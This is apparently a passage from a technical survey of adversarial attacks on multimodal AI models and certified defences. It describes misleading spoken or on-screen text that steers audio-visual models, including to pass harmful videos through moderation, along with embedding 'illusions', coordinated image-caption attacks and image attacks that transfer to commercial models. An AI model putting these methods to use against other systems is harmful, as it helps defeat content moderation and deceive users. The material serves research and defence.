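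On the picture questions, the voice reduced Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's accuracy from 76.7% to 63.8%. The model gave the attacker's answer 24.3% of the time, compared with never on unaltered clips. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, that rate rose only from 0.15% to 0.76%, so the large effect on WorldSense almost disappeared when the question was about the picture. However, the two tests also differ in other ways. MMA-Bench has 49 possible answers, and its misleading voice names an object, whereas the voice on WorldSense states the answer to the question.

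### One altered channel or two

Chen and Ghadiyaram also tested what happens when the voice and the on-screen text support the same wrong answer. These are the success rates on MMA-Bench:

| Model and question | Voice alone | On-screen text alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, picture | 24.27% | 50.34% | 83.13% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, sound | 34.93% | 46.17% | 83.43% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, picture | 0.76% | 2.60% | 2.60% |
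| Gemini 3.7 Flash, sound | 6.69% | 12.21% | 17.71% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, picture | 0.15% | 1.53% | 1.22% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, sound | 1.67% | 2.60% | 5.65% |

On picture questions, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B gave the attacker's answer at a higher rate when both the voice and the text were altered than the sum of the rates for each alone (74.6%). This effect depended on both channels naming the same wrong answer. When they named different wrong answers, the model chose the spoken one 20.5% of the time and the written one 57.6%. For the two Gemini models in the table, adding the voice to the text helped the attack only on questions about sound.

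Chen and Ghadiyaram found that attacks using on-screen text succeeded more often than attacks using a voice in every comparison, across four models and three sets of questions. This counts against the claim in *When speech lies to the camera* (Ghadiyaram, 2026) that attacks through sound alone may be more potent than the better-known attacks with written words. Her other argument, that a voice is a more natural part of a video than text pasted over the picture, doesn't depend on the success rates.

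Listeners usually noticed the voice when the attack was strong. Sixteen people watched videos and reported whether a voice had been added. At a fortieth of the loudest volume, they missed it in 77% of ratings, and the attack's success rate against Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on WorldSense was 21.9%, up from 18.3% with the voice muted. At the loudest volume, they noticed it every time, and the success rate was 54.7%. The 180 ratings cover eight conditions, or about 22 each, and the participants watched different videos from those used to test the model. The study therefore suggests that speech most people miss can have a small effect, but the figures are uncertain.

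Chen and Ghadiyaram then applied the attack to content moderation. Without the attack, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B labelled 26.2% of the harmful videos in MetaHarm, a collection from YouTube, as harmful. Adding a spoken sentence that called the video safe and told the model which label to return cut this to 8.0%, while a few reassuring keywords cut it to 20.4%. On harmful still images shown as videos, the sentence reduced detection from 35.6% to 13.5%. Both starting rates are very low, so these tests can't show how a competent moderation system would respond. The sentence also made the model less likely to label harmless videos as harmful, which suggests that it shifted answers towards "harmless" in general.

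The same model chose tasks for a robot from camera images and a spoken instruction, though no robot carried them out. It chose correctly in 180 of 200 trials, and adding an unrelated spoken sentence did not change that. When a voice named a competing task, the model chose that task in 50 trials. Adding matching text to the camera image raised the number to 140.

### Why the two attacks work

The optimised sound corrupts the encoder's output, so the language model receives vectors that no longer describe the recording. The sound has no meaning for a listener, and an attacker needs a model's weights to find it. The misleading voice, by contrast, requires the encoder to work well, because the model has to recognise the words before it can give them too much weight against the picture. PandaGPT, a 2023 model that handles speech poorly, gave the attacker's answer on WorldSense 25.3% of the time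 without the voice and 25.8% with it. Chen and Ghadiyaram attribute this small difference to weak speech recognition rather than robustness.

The scores inside Qwen2.5-Omni-7B support this account. Chen and Ghadiyaram compared the scores of the answer options in a late layer, with and without the voice, on 113 WorldSense questions. In 105 of them, the voice raised the attacker's answer more than it raised the other wrong answers. The same shift appeared in 27 of the 28 questions that the model answered correctly with and without the voice, so the voice influenced the model even when it didn't change the answer.

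It is less clear whether the model treats the voice as evidence or as an instruction. On Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the attack had a success rate of 23.2% when the voice named only the letter of a wrong option, 64.0% when it stated the option's content, and 81.8% when it read a sentence that another language model had written to suggest that option. A prompt telling the model to distrust spoken or written directions about its answer lowered the rate only from 60.6% to 58.8%. Chen and Ghadiyaram say that further work must separate how a model perceives speech, weighs modalities and follows instructions. *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen* (2026) helps with this by comparing conflicts between sound and text with conflicts between two texts, using the same hints about which source is reliable, so that sound can be ruled out as the cause if a model is misled equally in both.

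The two attacks call for different defences. A more stable audio encoder should hinder the optimised sound but would still pass on clearly spoken false statements. Chen and Ghadiyaram tried to correct the weighting by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on clips with misleading speech. The attack then succeeded 52.0% of the time, compared with 58.3% after the same training on unaltered clips. Training on misleading speech moved 107 answers away from the attacker's choice, but 48 of those were still wrong.

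### What a cross-modal experiment needs

An experiment needs a separate limit on changes to each channel, set to zero for channels that must stay unchanged. Hussain and colleagues set a limit for sound, but their tests include a limit of 1.0 on a scale from −1 to 1, so the added sound could reach full amplitude. Chen and Ghadiyaram set no formal limit, but they fixed the volume in their main tests and separately measured how loud and how noticeable the voice was.

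The experiment also needs controls to isolate the attack's effect. Altering each channel separately shows whether a combined attack does more harm, and adding random noise of the same loudness shows how much harm any extra sound would do. An unrelated but natural soundtrack is a useful third control. Chen, Chakka and colleagues found that swapping clips' soundtracks alone lowered the accuracy of VideoLLaMA2 and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B by roughly 15% to 25%.

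A test of altered sound should use questions that can be answered from the picture alone. Suppose a model answers 90 questions correctly and an attack on the sound leaves 20 of those correct, for a success rate of 78%. If silence would leave only 70 correct, then 20 of the 70 lost answers could be explained by the missing sound alone. This is a serious problem for the results on AVQA, because many of its questions require both sound and picture, so a wrong answer may be reasonable once the sound is unusable. MMA-Bench mostly avoids this problem, since accuracy on its picture questions fell by only about 1% to 5% when Chen, Chakka and colleagues replaced the sound with silence.

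Finally, the researcher has to check that the model used the unaltered channel before the attack, because a model can answer correctly without it. With the sound removed, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B still answered 46.6% of MMA-Bench's sound questions correctly and Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite answered 59.2%, apparently by guessing the sound from the picture. A model may also answer a picture question from the sound. Replacing the frames with black ones, or with frames from another video, would reveal this. *Senses Wide Shut* (2026) uses another check, in which a question contains one false detail about the picture or the sound and the model can choose to report the error.

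Attention weights are a poor substitute for such tests. When Chen and Ghadiyaram moved a misleading voice from early to late in a clip, its share of the attention to sound rose from 42.8% to 50.6%, but accuracy stayed at 23%. *Same evidence, different judgments* (2026) argues that an apparent preference for one modality may partly reflect where its evidence appears in the input, so an experiment should try more than one order.

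| Requirement | Hussain and colleagues | Chen and Ghadiyaram |
|---|---|---|
| Budget for each channel | For sound, up to full amplitude | No formal limit, but measured loudness and a listening test |
| Each channel altered alone | Sound only | Speech, on-screen text and prompt |
| Random-noise control | None reported | Yes, on WorldSense |
| Unaltered channel is enough | Not tested | Supported by the earlier silence test on MMA-Bench, but not tested on WorldSense |
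| Model used the unaltered channel | Attention weights only | No test with the frames removed or swapped |

Neither study tested an optimised sound on MMA-Bench's picture questions. VideoLLaMA2 would be a suitable target because it answers those questions almost as well when the audio is silent. If the encoder attack made it fail on them and equally loud noise did not, the missing soundtrack could not explain the errors.

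## Attacks on the representation that images, sound and text share

Hussain and colleagues pushed an audio encoder's output away from its original value without choosing where it ended up. Models whose encoders place images, sounds and text in one vector space allow a more precise attack, in which the attacker alters a picture until its vector is close to that of an unrelated sentence.

### How training brings matching items together

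ImageBind and AudioCLIP, two open models that cover images, sound and text, have a separate encoder for each modality, but all the encoders output vectors of the same length. Their developers used contrastive training. They took batches of matching pairs, such as photographs and captions, and adjusted the encoders so that each photograph's vector moved towards its own caption's vector and away from those of the other captions. If uᵢ is the vector of photograph i and vⱼ the vector of caption j, a common form of the loss is

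Lᵢ = −log [ exp(cos(uᵢ, vᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(uᵢ, vⱼ)/τ) ]

where cos is the cosine similarity and τ controls how sharply the loss separates close matches from slightly worse ones. The loss is small when a photograph is much more similar to its own caption than to any other in the batch.

Suppose the space had only two dimensions, with a photograph of a dog at (0.8, 0.6), the caption "a dog" at (0.6, 0.8) and the caption "a piano" at (0.8, −0.6). All three vectors have length 1, so the cosine similarity is the sum of the products. The photograph scores 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 with "a dog" and 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28 with "a piano". A zero-shot classifier gives a picture the label with the nearest vector, so it labels the photograph "a dog". If an attacker changes the pixels so that the photograph's vector becomes (0.96, −0.28), the two scores become 0.35 and 0.94, and the label changes to "a piano".

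Contrastive training can also align modalities that were never paired in training. ImageBind was trained without pairs of sound and text, but its vectors for a bark and the word "dog" are fairly close because both lie near the vectors for pictures of dogs. Other programs can then use the vectors to label, search or generate content regardless of the original modality, so one misplaced vector can cause errors in all of those programs.

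### Adversarial illusions

Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, altered pictures and recordings so that their vectors matched unrelated texts. The attacker minimises

1 − cos(E(x + δ), E′(t))

where E encodes the altered input, E′ encodes the target text t, and δ stays within an L∞ budget. The paper calls the attack cross-modal because the target belongs to another modality, although what the model misreads is the altered input itself.

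Zhang, Jha and colleagues used the models' weights to alter 100 ImageNet photographs by projected gradient descent, each toward a randomly assigned target label. The table shows how often a zero-shot classifier gave the target label, and the average similarity between the altered photograph and that label. The first row gives the same figures for unaltered photographs and their correct labels.

| Largest change to any pixel value | ImageBind | Similarity | AudioCLIP | Similarity |
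|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, correct label | 67% | 0.29 | 27% | 0.14 |
| None, target label | 0% | 0.09 | 1% | 0.07 |
| 1/255 | 93% | 0.57 | 90% | 0.36 |
| 4/255 | 100% | 0.87 | 100% | 0.65 |
| 16/255 | 100% | 0.96 | 100% | 0.78 |

The first two rows show why the attack is so easy. In ImageBind, a photograph is about 73 degrees from its correct label and about 85 degrees from a random one. The classifier's answer depends on that small difference, and an attacker can move an input much closer to a label than any real photograph is. A change of 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, was usually enough.

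The attack also worked on sound. ImageBind gave the target label to 67% of recordings at a budget of 0.01 and to all of them at 0.05, and AudioCLIP gave it to 93% at 0.005. The two models' budgets are not comparable, because ImageBind's budget limits changes to a plot of the sound's frequencies, while AudioCLIP's budget limits changes to the sound wave. An altered plot would also have to be turned back into sound before someone could play it to a microphone.

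The attacker doesn't need to know what the vector will be used for. Zhang, Jha and colleagues passed ImageBind's vectors for altered pictures to an image generator, and a separate classifier gave 64% of the generated images the target label. It gave the correct label to only 42% of the images generated from unaltered pictures. When the classifier was given the altered pictures themselves, it never chose the target label and labelled 77% of them correctly, compared with 85% of the originals.

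A test of text generation used thermal images of street scenes, altered to target a sentence about an armed criminal. PandaGPT described something unsafe in 64% of cases according to the paper's prose and 68% according to its table, but never did so for the original images.

Labelling is easier to corrupt than generation. Zhang, Jha and colleagues attacked ImageBind by querying it without access to its weights, stopping once the classifier gave the target label. They succeeded on 98% of pictures with an average similarity to the target of only 0.26, but the classifier's first choice was not the target label for any of the images generated from those vectors. When they extended the search to 100,000 queries, the similarity rose to 0.37 and the generator produced the target 38% of the time. A success rate on labels therefore overstates what an attacker can do to a program that needs a closer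 match.

### Defences against illusions

JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, gave little protection once the attack accounted for it. Compression initially cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 5% on ImageBind and 27% on AudioCLIP. When Zhang, Jha and colleagues included an approximation of the compression in their search, the rates rose to 88% and 94%.

They also tried to detect altered pictures by comparing each one with slightly edited copies of itself. For ImageBind, the average similarity between a picture and its copies was 0.88 for originals and 0.37 for illusions. For illusions built to survive JPEG compression, the average was 0.78, and their range overlapped with that of the originals.

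Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Illusion*, use a generative model to reconstruct several clean versions of an input and combine the answers. They report that this reduces the attack's success on ImageBind to near zero. The JPEG defence also looked strong until attackers planned for it, which is a reason for caution about this result. An adaptive attack would have to search through the generative model as well as the encoder.

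Zhang, Jha and colleagues doubt that certificates would help. They show one picture that still looks the same after an L∞ change of more than 0.3 and another that becomes a different image after a change of less than 0.3, so no single limit separates harmless changes from meaningful ones. This is a fair objection to using L∞ distance as a measure of meaning, but their own attacks stayed at or below 32/255 (about 0.13), and much smaller changes were enough for most of the damage. A certificate for that range would stop these attacks even if it did not cover larger changes.

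### Coordinated changes to a picture and its caption

An attacker who controls both a picture and its caption can alter the two together. Zhang, Yi and Sang (2022), in *Towards Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Pre-training Models*, found that altering both carelessly can be less effective than altering the picture alone. They attacked ALBEF and TCL, which combine the picture and text in a further encoder that produces a joint vector, and CLIP, which keeps a separate vector for each and compares them. The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 2/255 and replace one word.

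One task was visual entailment, in which the model decides whether a picture supports a sentence. Altering only the picture succeeded on 77.3% of ALBEF's test cases, and altering the picture and the sentence independently succeeded on 70.6%. Co-Attack, Zhang, Yi and Sang's method for coordinating the two changes, succeeded on 79.3%. The three attacks ranked the same way against TCL, with success rates of 72.5%, 66.5% and 76.4%.

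The geometry explains how two attacks can do less than one. Suppose the picture's change moves the joint vector by a distance a, the word's change moves it by b, and the angle between the two movements is β. If the movements simply add, the total distance is

√(a² + b² + 2ab·cos β)

With a = 3 and b = 1, the total is 4 if the movements point the same way, 3.2 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposed. If the angle is above about 100 degrees, the vector ends up closer to its starting point than if only the picture had changed. Real encoders don't add movements exactly, but Zhang, Yi and Sang measured angles across the whole range from 0 to 180 degrees for independent attacks. With Co-Attack, most angles were below 90 degrees.

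For CLIP, the attacker has to do the opposite and push the picture and caption apart. They start out close together, so moving both in the same direction would keep them close.

Co-Attack alters the text first, because words allow only a limited set of replacements. It then searches for an image change that moves the joint vector as far as possible from both the vector for the original image with the altered text and the vector for the original pair. The first distance measures what the image change adds, and maximizing the second favors image changes that reinforce the text change.

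Independent changes to the picture and the text can cancel each other out, but they don't always. When Zhang, Yi and Sang attacked ALBEF's internal vectors instead of its answer scores, independent changes to both inputs succeeded on 52.7% of the entailment cases, compared with 42.3% for changes to the picture alone. On CLIP, when the task was to find the right caption for a picture from Flickr30K, a collection of captioned photographs, the success rates were 56.2% for the picture alone, 64.0% for independent changes to both inputs and 73.8% for Co-Attack, which coordinates the changes. Co-Attack sometimes did worse than independent changes. On one measure of caption retrieval with ALBEF and the larger MSCOCO collection, it reached 58.8%, compared with 60.5% for independent changes.

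Later work improved on Co-Attack. *VLATTACK* (2023) alternates between searching for image changes and text changes, and it outperformed single-modality attacks and earlier joint attacks across five models and six tasks. In *Set-level Guidance Attack*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested altered pairs on models other than the one used to make them. The table shows their success rates on caption retrieval for changes made against ALBEF, with the same budgets that Zhang, Yi and Sang used.

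| Change made against ALBEF | On ALBEF | On TCL | On CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture only | 52.5% | 3.1% | 9.0% |
| One word only | 11.6% | 12.6% | 29.3% |
| Both, independently | 65.7% | 17.6% | 31.2% |
| Both, by Co-Attack | 77.2% | 15.2% | 23.6% |
| Both, by Set-level Guidance Attack | 97.2% | 45.4% | 33.4% |

Coordination helped against ALBEF but hurt against other models. Lu and colleagues explain that Co-Attack pushes a picture away from one caption, although several captions may describe it equally well. In about half of the failed transfers to TCL, the altered picture had stayed close to another correct caption. Their own attack pushes the picture, at several sizes, away from all its captions, which tripled the success rate on TCL. Co-Attack did transfer slightly better than independent changes when they made the changes against TCL and tested them on ALBEF.

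Most of the effect on CLIP came from the replaced word. Words chosen to attack ALBEF succeeded on 29.3% of CLIP's cases, and words chosen to attack CLIP itself succeeded on 28.3%. Knowing the target model gave the attacker no advantage, so replacing an important word probably damages a caption for any model. This kind of transfer differs from a pixel pattern happening to fool two networks.

### Why some attacks carry over to other models

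Zhang, Jha and colleagues found that illusions made for one version of OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP, succeeded on all of ImageBind's test cases, while those made for another version succeeded on none. ImageBind's developers had started from a CLIP model with the first version's architecture and mapped the other modalities into its space. Illusions made for both versions together succeeded on all of ImageBind's cases and on 90% of the cases for a partly trained copy of AudioCLIP that was still close to CLIP. They did not transfer to the finished AudioCLIP model.

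Amazon's commercial Titan embedding was harder to attack, and only 3% of illusions worked on it directly. Using the illusions as starting points for a query-based search raised the rate to 42%, compared with 30% for queries alone, at about $1.08 per picture.

Two research groups reported in 2024 that images made to jailbreak one vision-language model did not work on others, although text jailbreaks often do. To explain this difference, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) propose in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that changes to a model's input can transfer to another model, but changes to its internal representation cannot unless the two models' representations are arranged in the same way.

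They prove this for a simple case. A model computes f(x) = w · φ(x), where φ(x) is its internal representation and w is a list of weights. A second model uses the representation Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix. Both models give the same output for every input, so any change to the input affects both outputs equally. But adding the same change δ to both representations shifts the first model's output by w · δ and the second's by w · Qδ.

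For example, suppose one model stores two numbers as (a, b) and applies the weights (1, 0), while a second model stores them as (b, a) and applies the weights (0, 1). Both models output a. An attacker who subtracts 1 from the first stored number lowers the first model's output by 1 but does not change the second's.

If Q is a random rotation in H dimensions, the best internal attack on the first model is as likely to help the second model as to harm it. The average size of its effect shrinks to about √(2/(πH)) of the original, or 1.2% for H = 4,096.

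Gupta and colleagues then tested the idea by training ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. Pixel changes made for some of the classifiers worked nearly as well on the others, but changes to the representations in internal layers mostly failed to transfer. The exception was the first layer, where the representations had perhaps not yet diverged much.

Language models gave a similar result. When Gupta and colleagues fed in a jailbreak as a sequence of vectors instead of words, it rarely worked on an independently developed model. It transferred consistently among 13 versions of a single Llama model with different fine-tuning. The internal vectors of those versions had an average cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for unrelated models. A second measure of similarity, which ignores rotations, was as high as 0.99 for some unrelated pairs.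 This fits the proof, since the internal vectors of two models can have the same structure but differ by a rotation.

### Testing the explanation

The proof covers changes made inside a model, but an attacker who uploads a picture changes the input. If two vision-language models gave the same output for every combination of picture and text, they would fail on the same altered pictures, even if they represented those pictures differently internally. So when image jailbreaks don't transfer, the models must differ in how they respond to pictures, not just in how they represent them internally.

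In the models that Gupta and colleagues studied, an adapter converts the image encoder's vectors into a form that a language model accepts. They argue by analogy that, because the language model's real data is text, a picture acts like a disturbance to its internal state. To support this, they optimised the vectors after the adapter, using only the language model, and the resulting attacks transferred. They also found that no two models had similar image vectors at that point, which suggests that the adapters make each model's handling of images unique. They did not test models that combine image and text from the first layer.

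The results on retrieval fit this account less well. Pixel changes made for ALBEF succeeded in only 3.1% of cases on TCL, although the two models share an architecture and have no adapter of this kind. Illusions also change the input, and many failed completely on a different architecture. Hussain and colleagues' altered sounds transferred poorly too. Evidently, changing the input is not enough for an attack to transfer, and the size of the budget and the precision of the goal also matter.

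*Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that alters only pictures, changing each pixel value by at most 16/255 of its range, and needs no access to the target models' weights. The attack moves a picture's vectors towards those of a chosen target picture in three open models at once: CLIP, a small vision-language model called InternVL3, and DINOv2, which learned from images without captions. The researchers then asked commercial models to describe the altered picture in one sentence. A language model compared this description with a description of the target picture or, for Flickr30K, with human captions. A similarity above 0.5 counted as a success.

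| Model | ImageNet, chosen description | ImageNet, any wrong description | Flickr30K, chosen description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88.0% | 99.2% | 24.8% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 98.7% | 23.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 78.9% | 97.6% | 12.9% |
| Claude 3.5 | 8.2% | 66.7% | 15.5% |

Changes to images can clearly transfer to commercial models. The much lower rates on Flickr30K may come partly from the scoring. Li and colleagues point out that each human caption covers only some aspects of a picture, so a model's description can miss the reference even when the attack has worked. The 66.7% for Claude 3.5 is also hard to interpret. The weakest attack in the comparison scored 36.1% on that model and only 5.1% on GPT-5, so Claude's descriptions may often have differed enough to count as failures for reasons unrelated to the attack.

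These results may differ from the failed image jailbreaks because the attacks had different goals. To make a model misdescribe a picture, the attacker only has to change what its image encoder detects, and encoders trained on similar pictures may respond similarly to pixel patterns that suggest a dog. To jailbreak the model, the attacker has to steer the language model's behaviour through the adapter, where Gupta and colleagues found the least agreement. Li and colleagues' results are consistent with this explanation. Removing any of the three open models weakened their attack, and removing CLIP weakened it most, which they attribute to similarities between CLIP and the target models' image encoders. But the explanation is still a conjecture, because no experiment here tested both goals on the same models with the same budget.

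### Established results and conjectures

The evidence is strongest for attacks on a known model. An attacker with the weights of ImageBind or AudioCLIP can alter a picture so that the model places it closer to an arbitrary text than any genuine match, and the error carries over to programs the attacker never saw. The measured angles also support the explanation of why uncoordinated changes can cancel each other. A defender can't judge a pair of inputs by testing each one alone, and separate guarantees for each input do not combine into a guarantee for the pair.

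The correlation between similar representations and attack transfer is well supported. It appears in ImageBind's relationship to CLIP, in the contrast between the partly trained and finished AudioCLIP, and in the fine-tuned versions of Llama. However, related models also share training data and behaviour, so these cases don't establish that similar representations cause the transfer. Gupta and colleagues describe their similarity measures as heuristic and do not claim that the measures predict which pairs are vulnerable.

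Researchers mostly have to guess what happens inside commercial models. Zhang, Jha and colleagues suspect that Titan derives partly from CLIP, but they infer this from the attack's success. Some researchers argue that models' internal representations become more alike as the models grow. If so, Gupta and colleagues suggest, attacks that now work on only one model could start to work on many. Testing this would require attacking a series of increasingly large models with the same goal and budget.

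## Certified image classifiers

The success rates in the last two sections cover only attacks that researchers had tried, whereas a certificate rules out every attack within the budget. Two methods, randomized smoothing and designing networks to have a small Lipschitz constant, now produce certificates for classifiers trained on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories.

### Randomized smoothing

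Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter set out the standard method in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. It starts from any classifier, called the base classifier, and takes four steps:

1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in the picture and classify the result. Do this for a small batch of noisy copies, and take the most common label as the answer.
2. Classify a much larger, separate batch of noisy copies and count how many get that label.
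3. From the count, compute a number p that the label's true probability exceeds with high confidence, usually 99.9%.
4. If p is above one half, certify the picture up to the L2 radius R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, abstain.

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a share of a normal distribution into a number of standard deviations. For p = 0.9 it gives 1.28, because 90% of the values in a normal distribution lie below the mean plus 1.28 standard deviations. With σ = 0.5, the radius is therefore 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64, and no change with an L2 size below 0.64 can alter the winner of the vote.

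The proof relies on how much two clouds of noise overlap. When an attacker moves the picture by δ, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it. If δ is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the votes can't change much. The worst case for the defender is a base classifier that switches to another label at a flat boundary lying straight across the attacker's path. The label's probability then falls from p to

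Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

With p = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, a change of size 0.3 leaves the probability at 0.75 or more, and only a change of at least 0.64 can bring it down to one half. Cohen and colleagues were the first to prove a tight radius, meaning that nobody can derive a larger one from p alone.

This argument does not depend on how the base classifier works, so researchers can apply it to networks of any size or design, and they have extended it to text and to vision-language models. However, the base classifier must recognise noisy pictures, and noise with σ = 0.5 is severe because its standard deviation is half the full brightness range. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) compared classifiers trained with and without noise at this setting in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*. Training with noise raised certified accuracy at radius 0.25 from 4.8% to 51.8% on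 CIFAR-10 and from 0.4% to 52.7% on ImageNet.

### The cost of the votes

Even if every noisy copy gets the same label, p stays below 1, because a label with a slightly lower probability could have won every vote by luck. If all n votes agree, the lower bound at 99.9% confidence is p = 0.001^(1/n). This sets a ceiling on the radius:

| Unanimous votes | Lower bound p | Largest radius | Largest radius if σ = 0.5 |
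|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.5σ | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.2σ | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.8σ | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.3σ | 2.17 |

Each tenfold increase in votes adds less to the largest radius that can be certified than the one before. That limit is 3.8σ with 100,000 votes, and doubling it to 7.6σ would take about 5 × 10¹⁴ votes. Lin and colleagues needed 9.8 seconds for 100,000 votes on one CIFAR-10 picture, so at that speed certifying one picture with 5 × 10¹⁴ votes would take about 1,500 years. The practical way to certify a larger radius is to raise σ, but heavier noise hides more of the picture and lowers accuracy.

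Extra votes matter less when the noisy copies disagree. If 90% of them get the winning label and σ = 0.5, the certified radius is about 0.55 with 1,000 votes and 0.63 with 100,000, and it cannot exceed 0.64 with any number of votes. A tester who only wants to know whether pictures are safe at a small radius can therefore use a few thousand votes.

Taking the usual 100,000 votes is slow on large pictures. Lin and colleagues report 123.5 seconds per ImageNet picture. At that rate, the 50,000 pictures in the validation set would take 71 days. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) notes that researchers typically test smoothing on only 1% of that set.

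A smoothing certificate can also be wrong, since the noisy copies may be unrepresentative by chance. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) argue that even an error rate below 0.1% makes smoothing unsuitable where security is critical, and that reducing it requires significantly more noisy copies. The second claim is too pessimistic. If the classifier gives all 100,000 copies the same label, cutting the error rate from one in a thousand to one in a billion lowers the ceiling on the certified radius only from 3.8σ to 3.5σ, and three times as many copies would restore it. Chance errors are a much smaller obstacle than the number of copies needed in the first place.

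### Lipschitz-bounded networks

A classifier gives each label a score and chooses the label with the highest one. If the network has a Lipschitz constant of L, a change of size r to the picture moves the list of scores by a distance of at most L·r. The attacker makes the most of that distance by lowering the top score and raising the runner-up by the same amount, L·r/√2 each, which narrows the gap between them by √2·L·r. The label can't change until the gap closes, so the certified radius is

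R = (top score − runner-up score) / (√2 · L)

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on these networks, presents this as the central result of the field. With a gap of 0.5 and a Lipschitz constant of 1, the radius is 0.5/√2 ≈ 0.35. Multiplying all the scores by 10 would not change the radius, because it would multiply both the gap and the constant by 10.

Computing the certificate takes only one pass through the network and involves no randomness, but the certificate is useful only if L is both known and small. The usual bound on L is the product of the layers' constants, which can be far too high because consecutive layers often stretch different directions the most. If each of 32 layers can stretch distances by at most 10%, the bound is 1.1³², or about 21, and the radius in the example shrinks from 0.35 to 0.017.

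Designers avoid this by building layers that don't stretch any direction. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects a list of numbers without changing distances, so its Lipschitz constant is exactly 1, as is the constant of any product of such matrices. Training has to keep the matrices orthogonal as it updates them. It also has to reward wide gaps between scores, because a network with a constant of 1 still has small certificates if the gaps are small.

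### How LipNeXt reaches a billion parameters

Keeping matrices orthogonal used to be expensive. Most earlier methods trained an ordinary matrix and converted it into an orthogonal one at every step, which required operations such as matrix inversion. LipNeXt, the network by Hu and colleagues, changes the orthogonal matrix directly by multiplying it by a small rotation:

X_new = X · exp(A)

Here A is a skew-symmetric matrix computed from the gradient, meaning that its transpose is −A. The exponential of such a matrix is always orthogonal, and so is the product of two orthogonal matrices. The exact exponential is slow to compute, but large networks learn in small steps, which keep A small, so the first few terms of the series I + A + A²/2 + ... are close enough. This adds at most five matrix multiplications to an update. The small errors accumulate, so after each pass through the training data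 the program replaces every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

The network must also combine information from neighbouring parts of the picture. Most image networks do this with convolutions, which replace each value with a weighted sum of the values around it. Hu and colleagues prove that, if the picture wraps around at its edges, a convolution on a single channel preserves all distances only when it has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the channel by a fixed number of positions and possibly flips its sign. LipNeXt therefore drops convolutions and shifts a quarter of its channels by one position, some in each of four directions. Without the shifts, its accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures fell from 85.0% to 62.2%.

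Between matrices, the network takes the absolute value of three quarters of its numbers, which never increases the distance between two inputs. It then summarises each channel by its L2 length. Every part has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so the whole network does too, whatever its size. The proof assumes exactly orthogonal matrices, but rounding errors make the actual matrices deviate slightly.

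LipNeXt is fast enough to train at scale. On a machine with eight H100 processors, its billion-parameter version takes 8.9 minutes for one pass through ImageNet. BRONet, the network that Lai and colleagues built from orthogonal convolutions, takes 10.5 minutes with only 86 million parameters. LipNeXt is faster partly because it trains stably with 16-bit numbers, while BRONet needs complex numbers, which take up far more memory.

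### How the two methods compare

The table shows certified accuracy at different L2 radii. The smoothing figures all use σ = 0.5. Those for the single ImageNet network come from *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026), and the others come from the comparison by Lin and colleagues.

| Classifier | Unaltered pictures | Small radius | Medium radius | Large radius |
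|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10** | | | | |
| LipNeXt, 256 million parameters | 85.0% | 73.2% at 0.14 | 58.8% at 0.28 | 43.3% at 0.42 |
| LipNeXt, 512 million, extra synthetic training pictures | 92.7% | 81.7% at 0.14 | 68.6% at 0.28 | 55.8% at 0.42 |
| Smoothing, one network | 63.4% | 58.4% at 0.12 | 51.8% at 0.25 | 41.4% at 0.5 |
| Smoothing, several networks combined | 68.8% | 64.7% at 0.12 | 60.1% at 0.25 | 48.4% at 0.5 |
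| **ImageNet** | | | | |
| LipNeXt, 2 billion, trained for radius 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% at 0.14 | – | – |
| LipNeXt, 2 billion, trained for radius 1 | 41.0% | – | – | 22.4% at 1 |
| Smoothing, one network | 60.0% | 56.1% at 0.14 | 47.6% at 0.5 | – |
| Smoothing, several networks combined | 61.2% | 59.8% at 0.12 | 50.1% at 0.5 | 39.6% at 1 |

On CIFAR-10, LipNeXt does better at small radii, though some of its advantage comes from the synthetic pictures and some from the choice of σ, since smoothing is usually more accurate at small radii with less noise. On ImageNet, smoothing leads by 15 percentage points at radius 0.14, and at radius 1 the combined networks certify 39.6% of pictures to LipNeXt's 22.4%. However, LipNeXt needs much less computation, with one pass per picture where the combined networks used 100,000 noisy copies.

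Lin and colleagues list one smoothing method with much higher figures. UCAN, which uses asymmetric noise, reaches 78.4% on CIFAR-10 and 58.9% on ImageNet at radius 0.5. Asymmetric noise is stronger in some directions than in others, and so is the protection it gives, so UCAN's radius may not mean the same as the radii in the table.

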